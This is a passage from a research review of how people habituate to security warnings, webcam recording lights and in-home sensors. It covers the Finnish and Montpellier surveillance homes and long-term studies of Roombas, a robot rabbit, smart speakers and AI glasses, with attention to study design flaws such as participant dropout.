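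The group therefore became interested in changing how people respond to a warning as well as how it looks. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues proposed an experiment in which users would have to move a slider to dismiss a warning, so that the practised click would no longer work. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), in a longer article also called *The Fog of Warnings*, then reported two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment. They found that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, and that a different look or a different way of responding reduces the effect. They also argue that the carry-over is unconscious, so it may affect even people who could easily tell a warning from a notification if asked.

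In the Batman experiment, the messages most like the score box fared worst. If the result applies to lights at all, the Echo's ring should do even worse, because it looks the same for a timer and a false activation.

People may not notice even the signal itself changing if the change is small. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people dismissed the same message box many times in quick succession. When the text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, people who had seen the box more often were only about a third as likely to notice the change. If a company gave an existing light a new meaning, it could not count on long-standing users to notice, especially if the light looked almost the same as before.

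### A light beside a webcam

A recording light is much easier to miss than a warning that takes up part of the screen and requires a response. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues put 98 people in front of laptops with a small blue light next to the webcam and told them the study was about how people perform computer tasks. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk, and at some point the webcam came on for ten seconds. Then everyone took a short paper test, still sitting in front of the laptop, and the webcam came on again.

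Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, without mentioning the webcam. On the next page, people could choose from a list of events that included a light turning on. In a second experiment with 81 people, 37 saw only the blue light, while 44 also saw a large red camera symbol on the screen. The symbol blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking.

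| Indicator and task | Mentioned it without a prompt | Picked it from the list |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: blue light, computer task | 28% | 45% |
| First experiment: blue light, paper task | 0% | 5% |
| Second experiment: blue light, computer task | 16% | 41% |
| Second experiment: blue light, paper task | 3% | 5% |
| Second experiment: light and red symbol, computer task | 66% | 93% |
| Second experiment: light and red symbol, paper task | 41% | 59% |

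People might have picked the light from the list because it sounded plausible, so in the first experiment the researchers also watched the webcam's recordings. They judged that 49% of people looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task, which supports the figures from the list. Everyone who looked up during the computer task did so within four seconds, most of them immediately. Keeping the light on may therefore do little for people who don't see it come on.

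The red symbol helped people notice that something had happened, but there is no sign that it helped them understand what. In the computer task, 25% of those who had seen it reported that the webcam had started recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the blue light. The difference was not statistically significant, so the symbol may not have made understanding worse. Some participants described red arrows or shapes. Even with the ordinary light, 20 of the 44 people in the first experiment who noticed it did not report a recording, although some may have ticked one answer and moved on. Ruth would probably not be unusual if she misread the ring.

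The researchers had also surveyed 492 webcam owners online. Nineteen had seen their camera's light come on when they weren't using it, and 18 attributed this to normal behaviour or a mistake. The other had a computer virus that demanded money and switched on the webcam to frighten its victims. Most people who see an unexpected recording light seem to find an innocent explanation for it, and they will usually be right.

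The 45% figure does not by itself show habituation, because people can fail to notice a light the first time it comes on. Nobody in the experiment had weeks to get used to the laptop, and many were looking at something else. In the paper task, they were looking down at the desk. All of them owned a laptop with a webcam, so some may have grown used to such lights at home, but the experiment has no record of how they responded to their first one. If a researcher found that 45% of people who had owned a speaker for two years noticed its ring, that would not by itself show habituation either, since the figure could have been 45% on the first day.

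One result looks even more like habituation. Of the 24 people whose own webcams had come on unexpectedly before, 21% noticed the indicator during the computer task, compared with 57% of the 143 whose webcams never had. But 29% of those 24 people said they now cover their camera at home, compared with 10% of the others, and people who cover the lens have no reason to watch the light. The researchers suspect some hidden difference between the groups, and 24 people are too few to show whether habituation explains the result.

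The experiment also had a design flaw, which the researchers acknowledged. Everyone did the computer task first, so the light had already come on once before they started the paper task. That earlier exposure could in principle explain some of the drop from 45% to 5%. But the researchers found no significant link between noticing the light in one task and noticing it in the other, and where people were looking is a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

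### From a warning box to a ring on the counter

A family at dinner is more like the people doing the paper test than the students in the app store, because the speaker is nearby but everyone is looking at their food or at each other. If each of the three people at Maria's table independently had a 5% chance of noticing the ring, the chance that at least one of them noticed it would be about 14%. The real figure could be higher, because a speaker's ring may be easier to see than a tiny laptop light, or lower if the speaker is behind someone. Attention to the ring probably starts well below the 87% rate at which the students first rejected risky apps, so habituation may have less attention to reduce.

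Unlike a warning, the ring also confirms that Alexa has heard Tom. He may go on checking it for years when he asks for a song, just as people keep looking at the display when they call a lift. But he checks it because he wants a response, and during a false activation he hasn't asked for anything. A researcher who only watched Tom giving commands could conclude that he still notices the ring, and miss that he never sees it when Alexa activates by mistake at dinner.

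The ring is also harder to act on than the permission box. The box stopped the download until the student chose, and one of the choices was safe. The ring doesn't pause the conversation or offer a cancel button, so Tom would have to stop talking, or get up and mute the speaker after it had already sent the first words. If he does neither, the researcher has no rejection rate and can't tell whether he missed the ring or decided it wasn't worth getting up for.

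Habituation to a recording light probably follows the same general course, with a fast initial drop, partial recovery after a break and a spread to similar signals. These patterns appeared with several kinds of measurement, and brain scans showed the decline for ordinary screenshots as well as for warnings, so it would be surprising if a device's blue ring were exempt. However, the figures from the brain-scan and app-store experiments can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for a light in a kitchen.

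Warnings that change appearance are a poor model for recording lights. When a permission box changed colour or moved, its text still explained the app's request, but people can interpret a light only by its colour or pattern. If Amazon changed the colour of its speakers' light ring from day to day, users might look up more often, but they would have even less chance of learning what the light meant. A separate sound for false activations is more promising, and it fits the 2025 finding that warnings remain more effective when they differ from routine notifications. But the sound would soon become familiar in a home where the television sets off the speaker every evening.

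Simple changes to a light may not be enough. In a pilot test, Portnoff and colleagues made the webcam light blink once every two seconds, the fastest the laptop's hardware allowed, but this brought no significant improvement. The red symbol worked much better, but it differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The answer matters for a home robot, which has no large screen in front of its user but could signal with movement, for example by turning its camera away when it isn't recording.

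The white light on Meta's AI glasses is there for bystanders, many of whom will encounter a particular pair only once, for a few seconds, while they are busy with something else. They have no time to habituate to the light, so the webcam experiment is more relevant to them than the three weeks of permission boxes. Its results are discouraging, since most people who hadn't been told about the small light didn't notice it, even though it was right in front of them. The wearer's partner, however, may see the light come on several times a day at home and could become habituated to it.

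Noticing a recording light also helps little if the device can record without turning it on. Portnoff and colleagues cite an attack on older Mac laptops in which software switched on the camera but left the light off. They also note that laptop microphones at the time had no indicator. Users have good reason to trust the light only if the hardware prevents recording while it is off. Otherwise, watching it carefully could make them overconfident.

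The sessions in the webcam experiment lasted no more than an hour, and the three-week experiment used warning boxes on a phone. To measure habituation to the speaker's light ring, researchers would have to record how often people look up or stop talking from the day the speaker arrives, then change the signal in half of the homes after some months. This would probably require a camera in the kitchen, which the household would also have to get used to.

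## People who lived for months in homes full of sensors

Two research teams have put sensors into people's homes, left them running for months and repeatedly asked the residents how they felt. One team worked with ten Finnish households, and the other lent a flat in Montpellier to students for a year at a time. Residents in both places said they had got used to the sensors, but the Finns had mostly learned to keep private things away from them, while the students had mostly given up trying to do so.

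### Ten households in Finland

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) reports on the first six months of the Helsinki Privacy Experiment. The researchers fitted the homes of ten volunteer households with video cameras and microphones, and logged how the participants used their computers, smartphones, wireless networks, televisions, DVDs and customer cards. CNN later reported that the equipment doubled as a media centre, so it was also useful to the households. Most of the twelve participants were in their twenties and half were students, but one was 60.

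Participants filled in a questionnaire about stress every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months. *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance*, a summary from Aalto University, describes annoyance, concern, anxiety and anger in all but one participant. But on a standardised scale, the surveillance caused no problems as severe as depression or alcoholism, and according to CNN, none of the volunteers reported feeling stressed. A researcher who asked only about stress could have concluded that the participants didn't mind the surveillance.

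Participants particularly disliked that the cameras filmed them naked or having sex, and they missed being alone at home. One of their worst fears was that somebody would show the footage in public, perhaps after editing it to misrepresent them.

The researchers were surprised that the computer logs disturbed participants as much as the cameras did. People can stop noticing a camera on a shelf, but logging software is barely visible to begin with, so these participants were reacting to what they knew about it. Some went to internet cafés so that nobody could track their searches. People can evidently guard against recording they cannot see, provided they know about it.

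The participants' reactions levelled off after about three months, as they grew more used to the surveillance. Reactions can level off without disappearing. Suppose a participant starts making private phone calls in the street in the second week and moves her online searches to an internet café in the second month. If she changes nothing more after the third month, her reactions have levelled off, but she is still protecting herself every day.

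Oulasvirta and colleagues give a similar explanation for the plateau. Almost all participants changed their behaviour to control what the system could record. Some hid activities from the sensors and others moved them out of the home, until the intrusion was tolerable. Environmental psychologists describe privacy as control over other people's access to oneself, and by that definition the participants had regained some privacy.

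The new routines also made the home "fragile", as Oulasvirta put it, because an unexpected social event could call them into question or make them impossible. For example, a friend might drop in and start talking in front of the camera about something the host discusses only outdoors. A host who had simply stopped noticing the camera would have no such routine to disrupt.

According to CNN, 10 of the 12 participants said they had become accustomed to the lack of privacy, and 11 had started to change their behaviour to get some privacy back, so at least nine had done both. A survey asking only whether people had got used to the cameras could not have distinguished them from people who had never done anything to protect themselves. Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people can become accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it".

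One household left after six months because the loss of privacy and anonymity had grown unbearable. Oulasvirta told CNN that even the participants who were most critical and worried at first eventually adjusted. If that is literally true, the household that left was not among the most worried at the start, and its tolerance fell over the six months. Its departure would also make participants seem better adjusted in any later results, because those who found the surveillance hardest to bear were no longer included.

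The households had all answered an internet advertisement, so people who couldn't imagine living with cameras probably never applied. All ten had the equipment, so there was no comparison group to show how much stress people feel in an ordinary year.

### Four pairs of students in Montpellier

In *The paradox of privacy protection*, Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) approached the question through the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's theory of how people cope with stress. According to the theory, people judge whether an event threatens them and whether they can deal with it. If it seems more than they can handle, they feel stress and look for a way to cope. They may act on the cause, as Tom does when he mutes the speaker, which is called problem-focused coping. Emotion-focused coping changes the feeling instead, as when he decides that nobody at Amazon cares about his dinner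 conversation. Afterwards people judge whether their response worked, and if it didn't, they try something else.

Between 2018 and 2022, four pairs of students aged 23 to 28 each spent an academic year in a flat with more than 70 sensors, which tracked movement, interaction and energy use. The researchers interviewed them every month, at first separately and later together, for a total of 48 interviews. They then marked on a timeline when each resident mentioned a worry or a way of coping with it.

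Some worries were brief. Cathy was afraid that her friends' cigarette smoke would damage the sensors, and Élo came home one day to find everything on after switching it off before leaving. But residents continued to feel surrounded by sensors, doubt that companies would use the data honestly, and fear what the researchers would think of them. Flo said in December 2020 that residents sometimes swept the floor or washed the dishes because they knew somebody was watching.

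At first the residents tried to ease their worries. Béa left parts of the flat unheated, despite having always liked to be warm. Élo took comfort from the forms researchers had to fill in before they could see any data. Flo, who had been alone in the flat during a lockdown, spent a week with family in a quiet village.

Residents grew tired of this effort. By February 2021 Flo had given up trying to act like a perfect human being, which Roques and colleagues interpret as privacy fatigue. Residents then began to think differently about the data. In March 2021 Élo was no longer afraid, because the data no longer seemed important. Dany had concluded a year earlier that "our data are collected whatever we do". Finally, some stopped thinking about the sensors. Cathy said being watched had become normal. Haya said in May 2022 that they had completely forgotten about the cameras, which were "just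 part of the decor now".

Roques and colleagues use this sequence to explain why some researchers find a "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about their data but do little to protect it, and others don't. In the Montpellier flat, new residents worried and acted accordingly. Months later, some still worried but no longer did anything. A researcher studying the same residents might therefore have found no paradox in November and a clear one in May. Repeated surveys of the same people can test this idea on much larger groups.

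On this account, the residents first decide to stop protecting themselves because they are tired of it. Later they forget that there is something to protect, and the gap becomes unconscious.

### Forgetting the sensors while still worrying about them

The interviews are better evidence that residents got tired of protecting themselves than that they forgot the sensors. Roques and colleagues also found that the lasting worries came up throughout the year in all four years, and residents could hardly have worried about sensors they had completely forgotten. Both findings can be true only if residents forgot the sensors for most of the day and remembered them when something reminded them.

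The monthly interviews regularly asked about trust and fears, so they were bound to remind residents of sensors they might otherwise have forgotten for good. They may also have drawn out worries that hadn't crossed residents' minds for weeks. The interviews could therefore have distorted the results in both directions. Residents could also write in a logbook whenever they liked. If worries about the sensors had faded from the logbooks but continued in the interviews, that would be much better evidence of forgetting.

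The stages are also less clear-cut in individual cases. Élo dismissed the data as unimportant in March 2021 but still found the researchers' access forms reassuring in April, a reaction that Roques and colleagues place in the earlier, problem-focused stage. One such case matters because there were only eight residents, who lived in pairs and could reassure each other.

Flo swept the floor deliberately, to impress a researcher, and stopped out of weariness. Roques and colleagues call the final state habituation, but the sweeping was not an automatic response. The interviews also cannot show whether residents glanced at the sensors less often in the thirtieth week than in the first.

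Some of the things the residents stopped doing had never protected their data. Tidying up for the researchers changed how Flo appeared in the data but not how much the sensors recorded, so Flo lost little privacy by stopping and may have been relieved. Hiding an activity from a camera, as some of the Finns did, does keep information out of the recording.

Roques and colleagues describe their evidence as actual behaviour, but it consists of what residents said they did. The flat was an unusually good place to check those accounts because its sensors ran continuously and measured energy use. The readings might have shown whether Béa turned the heating back up in the cold weeks after Christmas.

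The residents also had good reasons to settle in. They paid no rent or bills, so anyone who found the monitoring intolerable would have had to find and pay for another flat. The researchers had turned away applicants who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, and had matched the pairs for how well they got on. Residents knew what the sensors collected and could stop the transmission of data at any time, and the data stayed within the research project. Roques and colleagues acknowledge that this reassuring arrangement may have made it easier to get used to the surveillance.

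Not everyone who has sensors at home for health reasons gets used to them. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place*, a 2022 review, describes some older residents who quickly forget the equipment and others who find it so irritating that they change their routines. *Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* includes one relative who became more frustrated over time and began to ask why anybody needed to know about each trip to the bathroom or the refrigerator. People may become more concerned over the months as they work out what the data reveal.

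The same trial shows how unreliable memories of getting used to something can be. One woman said in an interview that her husband had "quickly" forgotten about the sensors, but on a form at six months she had written that he seemed impatient for them to be gone. The researchers conclude that his wariness wore off, which may be true, but it can't have happened very quickly. The monthly interviews in Montpellier had drawbacks, but they made this kind of error less likely.

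People may notice a sensor's light rather than the sensor itself. Most participants in *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness* (2025) hardly noticed the sensors in their homes, but some disliked the flashing at night, and one needed a while to adjust. The 2022 review recommends concealing sensors or mounting them above the normal field of view, partly to address privacy concerns. This would spare residents some irritation, but it would also give them fewer reminders that the sensors were collecting the same data.

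### Two ways of getting used to it

The five explanations for why a person might seem unconcerned apply differently in the two studies.

| Explanation | Finnish households | Montpellier flat |
|---|---|---|
| Never knew about the recording | Unlikely, since they had volunteered for it | Unlikely for the sensors, but residents wanted to know more about what the data revealed |
| Stopped noticing | Possible, but most had built routines around the sensors | Cathy and Haya described something like it, without any measure of attention |
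| Gave up | Some remained opposed, and one household left | Good evidence in what Flo and Dany said |
| Had already changed their behaviour | Good evidence for nearly everyone | True in the early months, then less and less |
| Had good grounds for trust | Little sign of it | Partly, since Élo could name a real safeguard |

In Montpellier, even flatmates could appear calm about the same sensors for different reasons. In March 2020, when two students, Cathy and Dany, shared the flat, Cathy described being watched as normal, whereas Dany believed that nothing could prevent the collection of their data.

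Dany's belief was also partly wrong, at least about the flat, because residents could stop the transmission. Perhaps Dany thought of this as something for emergencies, or felt that switching off the data would be unfair to researchers who were providing free housing. Dany felt powerless despite having the option, and some owners of a speaker with an off switch might feel the same way.

Élo had better reasons to be calm. The researchers did restrict access to the data, and they stored it with a public research service under the French ministry of higher education. In *Digital well-being and stress*, Roques, Vidal and Cases (2022) had already reported that residents had fears but remained confident overall, although the residents wanted a better explanation of what the researchers learned from the data. An online experiment with 1,897 people, *Transparency of Intentions Decreases Privacy Concerns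 in Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2014), also suggests that people worry less about privacy when they know who is watching and why. Some of what looked like habituation in the flat could therefore have been justified trust.

Residents in Finland may have kept protecting their privacy for longer because their methods took little effort once set up. Making private calls in the street can become a habit, which is easier to keep up than trying to look tidy to an observer every hour at home. The studies also differed in their sensors, their length and what residents got in return, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. If it is right, Tom and Maria's agreement to talk about money upstairs should outlast any attempt to watch the blue ring.

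### Sensors that a household buys

A smart speaker such as an Echo is less intrusive than either experiment in one respect, because it is meant to send audio only after the wake word. The cameras in the Finnish homes recorded family life whether or not anyone was using them. Maria's household would probably have less to get used to, but it would also have fewer reminders, since nobody visits every month to ask how they feel about the speaker.

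Oulasvirta told CNN that everyone in the experiment had volunteered, whereas a person who buys a television gets surveillance along with it, and "Nobody volunteers for that." The participants also knew who was collecting the data and could question the researchers. The students in Montpellier knew that they would move out at the end of the academic year. Maria has no such end date, she cannot question the person who reviews a clip, and Amazon can change its terms after she has got used to the old ones.

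People's willingness to accept sensors from researchers is a poor guide to what they would accept from a company. *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease* reports that two in three participants with Parkinson's would consider letting researchers put a camera in the bedroom, mostly because they wanted scientists to understand the symptoms that occur there. Amazon could hardly expect the same willingness for a camera that helped it sell products. Even for research, 19 of 24 participants wanted no cameras in bathrooms.

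Payment also matters. In *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities* (2026), a resident of a care facility complained about having to pay, on top of rent, for an alarm "that constantly monitors what I do". The students in Montpellier received free housing in exchange for the same kind of monitoring. Someone who buys a speaker pays for it, like the resident, but has chosen the device and wants what it does.

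People can become attached to the device itself. For *Surveillance On/Off*, Mäkinen (2016) interviewed 13 people in Finland who had bought camera or alarm systems for their homes or country houses. One woman of 59 unplugged her camera whenever she was at home because she had a "nasty feeling" that someone could hack into it. But when it was off for some time, she missed being able to see what was going on at home and felt she absolutely had to have it back. She had got used to watching her home but still hated the idea of somebody watching her there, so asking only whether she had got used to the camera would have missed one of these reactions.

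Mäkinen also describes a more convincing case of forgetting than any from the Montpellier flat. A 64-year-old woman was sitting on the sofa with someone when they suddenly remembered that the camera was pointing at them. No researcher had prompted them by asking about it. They tried to work out whether it filmed all the time or only after an alarm, but weren't sure. They had stopped noticing the camera without ever properly learning what it did. Participants in the two experiments were much less likely to be that ignorant, because the researchers had told them what they were agreeing to.

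Another owner, a father of 36, always felt that his camera was watching him and was glad that it had no light that stayed on. He said he might get "a bit paranoid" if it did. He had also asked the supplier for an easier way to turn the camera off. This suggests that an owner who cares about being recorded may still prefer a camera without a recording light, because the light would remind him of a worry he couldn't easily act on.

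These owners had chosen their systems, and Mäkinen notes that many were fairly favourable to surveillance before they bought one. Other people in the home may have had no say. Guests at one man's country house, where he had cameras, asked whether they could safely use the sauna. He had to assure them that the cameras were off, and found it unpleasant that they doubted him.

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) draws on 28 interviews from 2025 about smart homes in Jordan, 16 of them with people who had also taken part in an earlier round. Households had come to see surveillance as normal because they thought it was convenient and technically necessary. After Jordan passed a data protection law in 2023, they increasingly justified it as legal, since the law is ambiguous about private homes. Their power over domestic workers often went unchallenged. An employer who says that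 everyone has got used to the cameras may be right about the family, but a worker who objects may keep quiet because they depend on the employer for a living.

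## Field studies of speakers and robots over months of use

Researchers installed equipment in the homes in Finland and Montpellier to watch the residents. Other teams have given households ordinary products, mostly robots and smart speakers, and followed how they were used over several months. These studies are closer to the experience of owning a device bought in a shop, and they describe well how use changes after the first weeks. But most of these researchers wanted to know whether people would keep using the product, and few asked whether owners trusted it or noticed what it recorded.

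### Thirty robot vacuum cleaners

For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robot appliance. They visited each home a week before the robot came, on the day it arrived, and again after two weeks, two months and six months. One household refused the final visit, so they completed 149 of the 150 planned visits.

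At two weeks, most households ticked "watch it for fun" on a list of things they had done with the robot, and children were excitedly switching it on. By two months the children had stopped, and at six months hardly any household still watched the robot for fun. Use changed much less between the second month and the sixth, so Sung and colleagues recommend at least two months for any study of routines. Some households stopped using the robot. One had done ten of the eleven things on the list at two weeks but none, including cleaning, at six months.

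At two months, participants struggled to remember and describe their remaining routines with the robot. One said she kept no more track of it than of her refrigerator or microwave. Another forgot that the Roomba had come from the researchers until they arranged the last interview. Direct questions produced so little information that Sung and colleagues instead had people colour in floor plans and sort stickers of household appliances.

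However, forgetting how often the robot ran last month doesn't show that a person would miss a light or a sound from it today. In a more relevant exercise on the final visit, the researchers asked when the robot made a sound. Most people who used it could name the start, stop and low-battery sounds, while others didn't know that it made any. Regular users had therefore learned the robot's signals, though they may not have noticed them every time.

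Participants rated the robot's intelligence, ease of use, usefulness and entertainment value, their attachment to it and its effect on the household. The ratings did not cover trust or privacy, which there was less reason to ask about because the Roombas of those years had no camera or internet connection. Privacy concerns still arose over the research itself. Participants disliked the idea of the robot keeping a log, and one household would not show the researchers its upstairs bedrooms and offices, where the Roomba did most of its cleaning. A robot vacuum with a camera would have gone into those rooms.

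Twenty-nine of the 30 households stayed to the end, so the six-month results include people who had lost interest in the robot. They may have been polite about it, because households could keep the Roomba if they finished the study and some felt guilty about neglecting it. When the researchers asked one household why it had run the robot only a couple of times in two months, its members talked about how often they should have run it.

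### A robot rabbit in the living room

In the largest of these robot studies with adults, De Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Opinions of the robot first fell and later rose, and the researchers link the rise to mere exposure. They published the interviews separately in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017), which describes what 21 participants told them between October 2012 and May 2013.

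The robot was Karotz, a plastic rabbit 30 centimetres high with moving ears, a light in its belly and a permanent internet connection. It took voice commands, read out the news and reminded people to put out the rubbish. One man used its camera from work to check on his home. All but one participant put the rabbit in the living room, so it could capture far more of their private lives than a Roomba could.

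Even so, the published results contain little about trust or privacy. The researchers sorted 1,663 statements from the interviews into categories such as curiosity, routine and emotional attachment, but had no category for either. If a participant named the microphone when asked about disadvantages, the count would not show it. Over the whole study, usefulness, social presence, enjoyment and attractiveness stood out as important for long-term acceptance. The later rise in opinions is thus evidence that people found the rabbit more appealing, but it doesn't show what they thought its maker did with the data.

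*Living with robots*, de Graaf's 2015 doctoral thesis, reports that people who have not yet adopted a social robot are more willing to accept one if they expect fewer privacy concerns from it. Once people live with a robot, considerations other than privacy explain whether they intend to keep using it.

After two months with a rabbit robot, a mother of young children said it had attracted a lot of notice at first, but now "you are not fully conscious of him anymore." She was talking about the robot as a whole. She might still have noticed if its light had come on during a family argument, but nobody tested this.

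Some participants moved the rabbit to another spot, switched it off when they went out or silenced it at bedtime. In a log, these actions would look just like attempts to protect privacy. But one man had learned to silence the rabbit because its noise annoyed him at night. A researcher would have been wrong to count this as privacy vigilance, or to conclude that he had become less vigilant if he later stopped because the rabbit had become quieter.

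### How an average can recover when nobody changes their mind

All 21 participants gave interviews before and on the day of the robot rabbit's arrival. Eighteen remained after two weeks, 17 after one month, 13 after two months and 7 after six months. Participants who completed the study could keep the robot, but this was a weak incentive for anyone who no longer wanted it.

Losing two-thirds of the participants can by itself produce a fall and a recovery in average ratings. Suppose 17 people first rate a robot 7 out of 10. Within a month, ten are disappointed and lower their rating to 4, while the other seven still give it 7. The average drops to 5.2. The ten then leave the study, and the average at six months is 7 again. Opinions seem to have recovered, although nobody has raised their rating.

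These ratings are invented, but something similar happened in the interviews. De Graaf and colleagues note that the participants at two months were more positive about the robot's benefits "with the rejecters of the robot having left the study". Whether dropouts also explain the rise in the questionnaires depends on how the analysis handled people who stopped answering. The clearest check would be to look only at people who answered all six times. If their own ratings fell and then rose, mere exposure would remain a good explanation, along with practice and better settings. The same team observed in *Long-term acceptance of social robots in domestic environments* that people do not automatically accept robots as they become more common in everyday life.

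Why people stop using a robot affects how to interpret changes in trust among those who remain. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, asked people from the 70-robot study why they had refused or abandoned the robot. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, and useful to keep them later. If people leave out of boredom, the remaining group may be about as worried about recording as the original one. But if they leave because they dislike having a microphone in the living room, average concern will fall with each departure, and living with the robot will seem to have reassured those who stayed. One of the ten Finnish households left for a similar reason.

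Between two weeks and one month, interview statements about looking for information fell from 10% of the total to 2%, or from about 37 to about 8, while statements about having become familiar with the robot rose from about 7 to about 52. Dropouts can't explain this change, because only one person left in that period. Part of it may be due to the interviewers, who adapted some of their questions to the stage they expected people to have reached. People had also mostly been looking for information about what the robot could do. Still, an owner who hasn't found out within the first month where the recordings go is unlikely to come across the answer while exploring the device later.

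### Trying to make speaker owners worry

In *Only If It Affects Me!*, a study mainly about privacy, Haug, Lanza and Gewald (2021) followed 24 people in Germany for six months. They used three interventions to trigger privacy concerns about smart speakers. These concerns were mainly a barrier to adopting a speaker and had less influence once people were using one. Participants said they would give up the speaker only if they were directly affected, and they dismissed information about the harm caused by third-party data leaks.

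This result suggests that inattention is not the whole explanation. If the participants had cared about recording and merely stopped thinking about it, a reminder should have noticeably revived their concern. But information about a data leak is a different stimulus from the light on a speaker, so the interventions could not show whether anyone had habituated to the light. Someone like Tom might be unconcerned by news of a leak and also fail to notice when the light comes on.

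The participants named a condition under which they would act, so they don't sound entirely resigned either. But that condition covers only harm they would notice, so they would keep waiting if someone misused a recording without leaving any sign at home.

Concern can also have less influence on what people do without getting any weaker. Someone with doubts can avoid having a speaker by not buying one, but once it is in their home, they have to act to get rid of it. Suppose Maria is slightly more worried than enthusiastic about a speaker. She would not buy one, but if Tom received one as a present and plugged it in, she might let it stay rather than ask him to remove it.

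The 24 participants were predicting their own behaviour, and despite what they said, some might keep the speaker after a personal loss or unplug it after a frightening news story. Giving up the speaker is also the most drastic form of protection, and a person who would never go that far might still mute it before a private conversation. The study's setting is typical of the field. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), which covers research up to 2021, found that 94% of the studies with human participants recruited all or most of their participants from North America and Europe.

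*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* describes a survey of 1,160 people in which Liao and colleagues found that users of voice assistants had fewer general privacy concerns than non-users and more confidence that Amazon and Google would keep their data safe. If concern keeps some people from buying a speaker, owners will be less concerned than other people from the first day. Only a study that follows people from before the purchase can show whether use reassured them or they were never worried.

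Owners may also object but find that the product makes it hard to refuse. In *It did not give me an option to decline*, Chalhoub, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) observed six British households with smart home products over six months and found that consent was easy to give and hard to withhold. Someone who tries to refuse in the first week, fails and gives up will look as unconcerned in the sixth month as someone who never minded. The households also used devices in ways they had not originally planned. If a family buys a camera to catch burglars and later points it at the baby's cot, its original decision about privacy no longer covers what the camera records.

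### Newer speakers, robots and glasses

The Roomba of 2007, the rabbit of 2012 and the speakers in the German study could not hold a conversation as assistants with large language models can. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that much of the research on long deployments predates robots with language models. It also notes that most studies of robots outside the laboratory look at single encounters or lump different users together, and that few follow the same people over time.

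Some recent studies last long enough but include very few people. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) used logs, audio recordings and observation to follow one adult with Down syndrome who had Alexa at home for nine months. The assistant became part of their daily routines, even though it recognized their speech poorly. People can evidently build routines around a device that often fails them, so a settled routine is weak evidence even of trust in the device's competence.

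*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis who had a robot at home for 18 months. During the study, the researchers replaced customised robots with commercial ones that looked identical. One participant was confused because the counter of days since first activation had reset, but the others reported no difference. The participants' conditions may partly explain this, but a change in how a robot stores conversations would be even harder to notice than a replacement robot because it would not be visible.

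Researchers are putting Echo Dot speakers with a conversational assistant called Robin into older adults' apartments in an assisted living community in the United States. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) explains that Robin's language model runs on the team's own servers, which comply with American health-privacy law. Alexa's standard features remain available on the same speaker, so a resident who has good reason to trust the researchers with a remark to Robin could easily extend that trust to a request that goes to Amazon. To find out whether this happens, the team would need to ask questions like those in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), whose researchers placed Echo Show devices in older people's homes and asked participants where the information was stored and who could see it.

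*Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon's robot Astro spent two months in a home. The team tried out typical tasks there and filmed the robot and its usability problems. People recruited online then rated the robot's trustworthiness after watching the film for 2 minutes and 43 seconds. Their ratings may help predict who would buy a robot, but they can't show how living with one affects trust, and nobody who lived with Astro rated how far they trusted it.

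The most detailed account of AI glasses in everyday use is *VisionClaw* (Liu et al., 2026), in which members of the research team that built the system wore always-on glasses for several weeks. An AI agent connected to the glasses could see and hear what the wearer did and carry out tasks such as sending email. At first the wearers mostly asked about weather, news and products. In later weeks they drew on calendars, lab notes and logs of earlier days. One wearer imported years of records from Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote, and could then ask what had happened on the same day five years before.

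The wearers gave the agent more of their data over time, although they had limited trust in its competence. They would not let it email important contacts or buy anything without checking on a screen, and one called giving it commands a "lottery". Liu and colleagues explain the growing use by the agent's usefulness, which increases as it gets more data and so encourages people to supply more. An owner could therefore share a lot of data without deciding that the company behind the device deserved it.

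The wearers also worried less about their own privacy than the team had expected, which Liu and colleagues attribute to all data staying under the user's control. The wearers knew the system's architecture, so their trust may have been partly justified. But the glasses relied on Gemini Live, a model that runs on Google's servers, so the wearers could not control every step themselves. Ordinary buyers would know far less about who controls the data and where it is processed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the wearers' technical knowledge may have made them more accepting.

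Wearers who had not built their own glasses were less relaxed, though their discomfort was about recording other people. In a study published in 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues had owners of camera glasses keep a diary for two weeks. *Black Mirror?* (2026) summarises the result as persistent discomfort about recording around strangers and uncertainty about when it was appropriate. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the discomfort would have worn off. The diaries also cover only the wearers' side, so, as *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) points out, they don't measure how often bystanders noticed that someone was recording them.

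### Where attention to recording fits

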